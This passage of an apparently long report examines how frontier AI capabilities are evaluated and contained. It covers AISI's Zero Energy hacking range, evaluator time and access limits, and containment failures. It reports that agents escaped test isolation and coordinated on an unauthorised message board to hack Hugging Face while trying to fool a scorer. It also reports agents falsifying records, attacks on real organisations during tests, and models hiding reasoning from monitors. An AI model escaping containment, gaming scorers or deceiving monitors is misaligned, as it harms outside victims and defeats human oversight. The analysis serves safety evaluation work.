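Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate. If a model completes all five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be close to 100%, but it could also be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate would complete all five about one time in twenty. At 55% its time horizon is only a little over 16 hours, while at close to 100% it could be many times longer.

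The shorter tasks don't help much. On METR's curve with β set to 1, a model with a 50-hour horizon would complete 98.0% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 500-hour horizon would complete 99.8%. METR would need hundreds of one-hour tasks to tell them apart, and a handful with faulty scoring would be enough to hide the difference.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks had also become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest of them, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model reaches the top of a test, a stronger one can't score any higher, so the test no longer shows how fast models are improving. It also can't show that a model is below some higher danger level. If a developer's capability threshold were a horizon of 40 hours, an estimate of at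 least 16 hours wouldn't show which side of the threshold the model was on.

Writing harder tests takes months, and models improve in the meantime. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a test takes five months to build, leading models will have about twice the time horizon when it is finished as they did when work began. Its designers therefore have to forecast how capable future models will be in order to make the test hard enough.

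### Zero Energy and the failed forecast

AISI's forecasts had already been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. The February estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply it by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even that trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from it or the start of a faster one.

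After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), posted on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network, while Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

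Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for privileged administration, and software that guards individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

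The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but it had no login credentials. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the research network's administrator account and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can sometimes log in with this kind of hash without unscrambling it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
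| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

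The results also depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of these successes would have been failures under the 50-million-token limit used in some of AISI's earlier tests.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, but each of those had a planted weakness, so models may have had less need for original research. Not seeing it there was therefore only weak evidence that a model couldn't do it.

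#### The timing

AISI carried out its test runs on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks after that. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been available for nearly three months, since 3 September.

OpenAI had already placed both models at its Critical level for hacking, and AISI believes its results support that rating, so neither result revealed a danger the company had overlooked. But if a company's own tests had missed the ability, a result that arrived three months after release would have come too late to affect the decision.

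#### The setup error

A misconfigured router gave the models an advantage that AISI did not intend. They could fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the misconfiguration.

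The models therefore solved an easier range than the one AISI had forecast, and the intended version might have gone unsolved for longer. But the error probably doesn't explain the whole result. Sol failed every attempt, presumably with the same advantage, and the Astra models still had to get from the internal servers to the administrator's hash. AISI plans to test future models from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the error mattered.

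Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

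The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the models' abilities probably exceed the results. This is correct about elicitation, since further effort could only raise the best score on this range. But the inequality in the first section compares different ways of using a model against the same target, so success against a network with a faulty router and no defenders doesn't put a lower bound on success against a network without those weaknesses.

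Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

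#### Repeated revisions

AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, and progress still outran them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should revise downward about as often as upward. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the method reacts too slowly, although a few revisions within one year are weak evidence. AISI could compensate by designing each new range for models well beyond its central forecast, but every model might then fail for a while, and testers would learn little from the range.

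The same doubt applies to the next forecast. Haigh expects openly published models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open models lag the leading ones by 4 to 6 months. Counting from Astra's release, they would catch up between January and March 2027. But AISI warned in its report on open models that its findings don't predict whether those models will repeat the recent "jumps" made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models could take much longer to catch up if the jumps depended on methods that open-model developers don't have.

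### Abilities that do not come in human bundles

Even an accurate result on one task may be a poor guide to performance on others. People who have one ability often have related ones. Someone who can prove a theorem in university mathematics can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, so an examiner who has seen the proof needn't check the addition. Tests for people depend on such connections, but evaluators can't assume that the same ones hold in a language model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered models' scores. An examiner wouldn't expect such changes to have that effect on a person who could do arithmetic.

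Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. They can't observe an ability such as verbal reasoning directly, so they give many people many tests and look for hidden factors that would explain the pattern of scores. With a single factor, the model is

x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij,

where x_ij is person i's score on test j (measured from the average), f_i is that person's hidden ability, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on the ability, and e_ij is measurement error. If one factor explains why people who do well on some tests also do well on others, psychologists have some evidence that those tests measure the same thing.

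Researchers have applied this method to language models, and Kearns argues that the abilities they find often reflect little more than the model's size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests tend to rise together. Similarly, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated in a study of schoolchildren aged 5 to 18 because both increase with age, but they are not parts of one ability.

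If size explains 80% of the variation in each of two skills, and the skills have nothing else in common, the correlation between them will be 0.8 across models of all sizes. Among models of the same size, the correlation will be zero, so a model's score on one skill will not help predict its score on the other. A tester who had seen only the 0.8 correlation might wrongly treat a poor result in chemistry as evidence of weakness in biology.

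Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict an AI system's performance from its size, data and training compute. Kearns finds a different fault in their methods for estimating abilities, which ignore measurement error and so fit the benchmarks used too closely. His own model combines the two approaches, using a system's size to predict its hidden abilities and those abilities to predict its scores, with some error. On a large set of public leaderboard results, his model fitted better than the psychologists' model on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model.

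This method could help testers decide which benchmarks measure the same ability. But it estimates the connections between abilities from existing models, and a model trained in a new way may not share them. Kearns also used ordinary reasoning and language benchmarks, so his results don't show which harmless tasks are good proxies for dangerous ones.

Hacking tests show an unexpected pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware.

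| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Small differences like Sol's could be due to chance. But if the pattern is real, the difficulty labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models.

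Sol failed 86% of the easy challenges but could solve about one in six of the hard ones. To save money, testers sometimes start with easy tasks and skip the hard ones if the model fails. That approach is sensible for testing people, but a tester who used it on Sol might have missed its ability to solve some hard challenges.

#### Groups of agents

A test of one agent may also be a poor guide to how a group of agents behaves. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why a group's behaviour is hard to predict even for someone who knows every member's preferences.

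Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each willing to riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the first person would riot alone, even though the crowd would be almost identical.

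Tests of individual AI agents may not predict what a group of them will do. "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first person riots. Testing each person alone would identify only the one who riots unprompted, and it would give the same result for both crowds. AI agents that read each other's messages could behave in a similar way, although nobody has shown that they follow fixed thresholds.

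Copies of one model may also be more alike than people are, which makes a chain reaction easier. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule on its own, and always copies any other agent that breaks it. Testers who run a single agent 100 times have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a company then runs 1,000 agents together, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the rule on its own and all the others follow. To find this out before release, testers would have to run a large group of agents with the same means of communication they will have in use.

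### Sudden jumps and smooth averages

Researchers disagree about whether new abilities really appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but that particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion.

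*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many such cases. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test requires all n tokens of the answer to be correct, its score is roughly

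p^n.

Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Improving a model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 80% raises its score only from 0.1% to 11%, but improving it from 80% to 95% raises the score to 60%. The score seems to jump even though the model has improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, both of them all-or-nothing.

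The reply is convincing about many of the published examples, but it matters less for dangerous abilities. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones hasn't stolen the data. For harms like this, the relevant score is all-or-nothing, and it can rise sharply from one model to the next even if every underlying skill improves gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation suggests that testers could get more warning by measuring success at each step. As the earlier calculation for a 32-step attack showed, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would probably fail all ten of ten attempts, but a tester who measured the steps would see how close it was. Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but testers can't tell from that alone how close it came. They also can't tell from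 two scores of 0% on Irregular's elite challenges whether Astra was nearer to success than Sol.

Forecasters can already make useful predictions from partial results. Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed observational scaling laws, which reduce a model's scores on many benchmarks to a few numbers and use those to predict its performance on other tasks. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves that they could predict from weaker models. Kearns's method is meant to improve on theirs. These methods can only estimate how a model with a given general ability will do on a task that somebody has already specified and tested on other models. They don't predict when a company will find a better training method.

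Aggregate measures provide the best evidence that progress is predictable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen fairly steadily since 2024. METR estimated in 2026 that the time horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's February figure for hacking. If such trends continue, a developer can estimate its next model's general capability months ahead and start building harder tests before it needs them. The trends also count against the idea that models will suddenly improve at everything at once.

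An average can rise smoothly even when the abilities it combines change suddenly. Suppose an index is the average score on 50 skills, and one skill jumps from 5% to 95% between two models while the rest stay the same. The index rises by only 1.8 points, which would look like ordinary progress. If a different skill makes the same jump with each new model, the index will rise in a straight line, even though no skill improved gradually. If the skill that jumps is hacking, a developer watching only the index would have no reason to treat the new model differently from the one before.

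## Running the tests: time, access and containment

A developer can't tell from an index that averages many skills whether its newest model is unusually good at biology. Testers have to check biology specifically, usually in the last few weeks before release. Their findings depend on how much time they have and which versions of the model they can use. They also have to run the model without causing the harm they are looking for.

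### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

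OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards a customer would encounter. Others had the biological classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, switched off, leaving only the refusals the model itself had learned. A "railfree" version had neither kind of protection, which made it a helpful-only model for biology.

SecureBio found the model very capable but saw no clear jump in ability over its predecessors. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, the model scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The human expert baseline is 21.6%. The model improved slightly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

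The most important finding was about safeguards and came from a SecureBio benchmark that measures whether a model will help someone evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

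Customers would probably not have noticed the fault, because the classifiers blocked every request in the versions with full safeguards. But anyone who got past the classifiers, or had permission to use the model without them, would have met almost no further resistance. A tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate and missed the problem.

Eighteen days was therefore enough to run existing tests, report a fault and check the repair. Designing a hard new test takes longer (AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy), as does studying how much the model helps beginners over months of laboratory work. OpenAI also knew which behaviour it had to correct, so a perfect result on the benchmark that exposed the fault is weaker evidence that the repair worked than a perfect result on a new one.

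SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If the report had contained a serious new finding, OpenAI would have had only one full working day to act on it without delaying the launch.

### How long evaluators get

SecureBio had plenty of time by recent standards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

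| Evaluator | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | 3 days |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days (15 weekdays) |

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects the time shortage to get worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

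A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding a weakness within 20 working days, and its daily chance of finding it stays the same until it succeeds. The team would have a 41% chance of finding the weakness in 15 days and a 13% chance in four. Real testing progresses less evenly, because some tests take a week to set up and produce no results until they are finished.

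More time for testing doesn't help if the company disregards the results. In May 2025, CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products over safety* reported that, according to industry experts, companies were taking more and more shortcuts in testing. That April, OpenAI had released a model even though some expert testers had told it before the release that the model's behaviour felt "off". The company later called this the wrong decision.

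Long tests also pose a legitimate difficulty for companies, which keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Twenty days with an early version may reveal less about the product than a week with the final one. SecureBio's second assessment of Astra suggests a workable compromise, in which the evaluator starts early, while there is still time to correct faults, and repeats the most important tests on the launch candidate.

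### What testers need access to

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The mechanisms in the previous sections partly show what it could mean, because each kind of access addresses a different way that testers can miss an ability.

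| Missing access | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| A version without refusals or filters | Abilities behind a refusal, and weak safeguards behind a strong one |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed, held back or suspected a test |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that the model withholds |
| The model's internal activity | Recognition of a test that it doesn't write down |
| A large computing budget | Success on long tasks |
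| The final version | Changes made after the test |

Fine-tuning is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to replace. It restored full performance in AISI's auditing game, but an evaluator who can only send prompts to a closed model can't fine-tune it, however much time the company allows. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is also a reason to give evaluators white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings.

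Evaluators also need to know that they tested the right model. SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so SecureBio was relying on OpenAI's word. An evaluator can repeat some tests on the public product after release, but that product has its safeguards on, and the comparison would not have exposed the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

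Companies limit access partly to protect their weights and methods. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train on them, deliberately or by accident. In August 2026 Google tried out a way to protect both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a model and a confidential test together inside a secure computing environment that hides the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluator.

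This should make scores on secret question sets more trustworthy. It is less useful for finding hidden abilities, because evaluators can't see the weights and so can't study the model's internal activity directly. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model well behind the most capable ones of 2026.

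### Independence from the company

Evaluators need a company's permission to access its unreleased model, and they will need it again for the next one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

An evaluator may have to accept limits on what it can examine and publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out in unusual detail the terms of METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, described below. OpenAI chose the dates within scope, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The private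 version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one.

The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't judge how much the concern changed the report's emphasis, and any evaluator that depends on voluntary access will always have the same concern.

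METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits in the investigation. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

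In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in the same arrangement. Embedded evaluators could follow a model for months, see versions that the company never releases, and avoid the rush before a launch. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to other companies. An evaluator whose employer earns money from a product has a stronger conflict of interest than one who only works in the same building as its developers.

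Even a fully independent evaluator with inside access has to produce credible results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. METR's team, for example, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but most were far too long to read in full, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit, they mistook the name of one of the main agents for the name of a project phase. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

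METR thinks a full investigation would take much longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that, even with deep access, it would take weeks or months to establish which training caused such behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work.

### Testing as a source of risk

A developer normally tests a model to prevent harm, but a test can also cause harm. Testers looking for hacking ability switch off the safeguards, supply tools, allow a large budget and run many attempts at very hard problems. These choices make the test more likely to detect that ability, but they also create the conditions in which a dangerous model could do the most damage.

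The earlier release example can include this risk. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, f the chance that a dangerous model gets out of the test, and M the loss if it does. Testing then has an extra expected cost of

p × f × M.

In the example, the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, and testing before release was worth 4.6. If f is 20% and M is 100, the extra expected loss is 1, and testing is still worth 3.6. If a dangerous model would always get out, the extra expected loss is 5, and the developer would do better to withhold the model without testing it. Even an evaluation that takes little staff time may therefore not be worth running without better containment.

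#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of this kind. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another and no unrestricted internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got both. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

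Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

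The agents were trying to pass the test when they attacked a real company, which nobody had told them to do. Many of them had impossible problems. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so much of the effort could not have improved their scores.

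Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but they were a minority. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little about how many would join, for the reasons Granovetter's crowd illustrates.

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier.

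- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity put an internal service out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
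- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed and failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them. The leaders who handled the July failure did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using one weeks earlier.

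OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it had not applied those monitors to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and a monitor usually seems effective on a case its designers already know.

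The company now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also building more isolated test environments and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

#### Other incidents in the same summer

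Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. Axios reported that Meta had described similar escapes from its own test environments ("OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks", 2026).

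In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for these disclosures but argues that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The company could see that somebody had broken in, but without OpenAI's records it couldn't tell that the intrusion came from a test or learn how the agents had reasoned.

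AISI also had an incident, although its agents did not have to escape from anything. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation. In 10 of its 122 runs of one challenge, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, seven models were tested, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions while GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The actions included sending malicious files to real people and leaving behind accounts that later agents could use.

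AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It ended the tests, isolated the environments and later that day disabled access to the models for all its users.

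The missing instructions may have mattered a lot. In AISI's later simulated exercises with GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit ban on internet access prevented nearly all the attacks on outside targets. Clear instructions take little effort to write, so testers should give them. But even rare failures would be too many if the targets were real, and a test of maximum ability has to allow for a model that ignores its instructions.

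### Containment for the highest plausible ability

OpenAI had tested and validated the environment from which its agents escaped. According to its technical report, the controls balanced security and usefulness based on the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". Designing controls this way is natural, but it assumes that the developer already knows roughly what the model can do, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

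Suppose a developer's best estimate of a model's hacking ability is 80 on the scale used earlier, with a standard deviation of 20. Containment that holds any model up to 80 has an even chance of being too weak. Containment that holds up to 100 is too weak about 16% of the time, and raising the limit to 120 reduces this to about 2%. The developer should choose a limit from the upper end of the range, and a higher one if an escape would be very harmful.

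Containment also has to withstand the combined ability of everything running in the environment. A barrier that would stop one agent for a month may not stop hundreds that share their discoveries. OpenAI concluded that the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any of them could alone. Testers who intend to run a thousand isolated agents should therefore plan for the possibility that the isolation fails and the agents cooperate.

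Several barriers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in a thousand tests. If all three depend on the same software, a single flaw can defeat them all, and the chance of all three failing may be close to 10%. One lesson OpenAI drew from the incident is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent.

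The incident surprised even specialists. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. A developer that had planned only for the behaviour most people expected would have been unprepared for it.

Strict containment makes tests worse because a model without internet access can't use tools and information that a real attacker would have, so its score may be too low. Some organisations have accepted this drawback. Exame (2026) reported that Anthropic had tightened its evaluation rules in November and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access. While the suspension lasts, Anthropic will know less about what its models can do online.

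Containment can also conflict with outside access. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led it, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the model and had to rely on records of what it had already done. Giving evaluators versions without safeguards also carries a risk, since each organisation with access to them is another place from which they could cause harm.

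Testers can reduce the conflict by loosening the conditions in steps. They can begin with a few agents, a simulated internet and close monitoring, then add agents, budget or real access only after earlier results show how capable the model is. The same logic applies to exploratory wells and to the limited internal use through which OpenAI learned about its long-running model. This approach is slow and hard to fit into a four-day evaluation.

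### Models in use before release

The model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no release date, so tests scheduled around a release would not have covered it. Models without a release date are common. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic reported that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

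On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release some of their newest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

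The sources' two main reasons were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and that the most advanced models increasingly concealed their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some internal models had produced misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, testers are losing one of their best ways to tell whether a model could not do a task or held back.

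These claims come from unnamed people describing unnamed models, and outsiders have no test results to check them against. A few dozen worried employees may also not be typical of the staff at two large companies. But the account fits what both companies had already disclosed about their models' behaviour in tests, and neither company's reply to Axios amounted to a denial. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

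Anthropic's point is correct because elicitation has to cover both misuse and harm that the model causes unprompted. Keeping a model inside the company largely prevents customers from misusing it, as long as nobody steals the weights, but does much less to prevent unprompted harm. A company's own staff may give a model access to source code, credentials and the systems that train its successors, which few customers could offer. OpenAI's agents had reached administrator level on a research cluster before anyone stopped them, and this did not require a public release.

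A developer therefore needs evidence about a model's abilities before its own staff use it with tools, as well as before customers do. OpenAI has moved partway toward this by requiring reasoning monitors whenever its Astra-class models use tools, including in ordinary internal work. Outside evaluators are further behind, because companies mostly invite them in when a launch is near. An evaluator who arrives at that stage would never examine Model 2. Embedded evaluators could, if their agreement covers the models a company keeps for itself.

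## What it takes to show that a system cannot do something

If a model can't cause a particular harm under any conditions, it needs no safeguards against that harm, whether it is used inside or outside the company. To rely on this, a developer has to argue from tests the model failed that it lacks the ability.

### Safety cases

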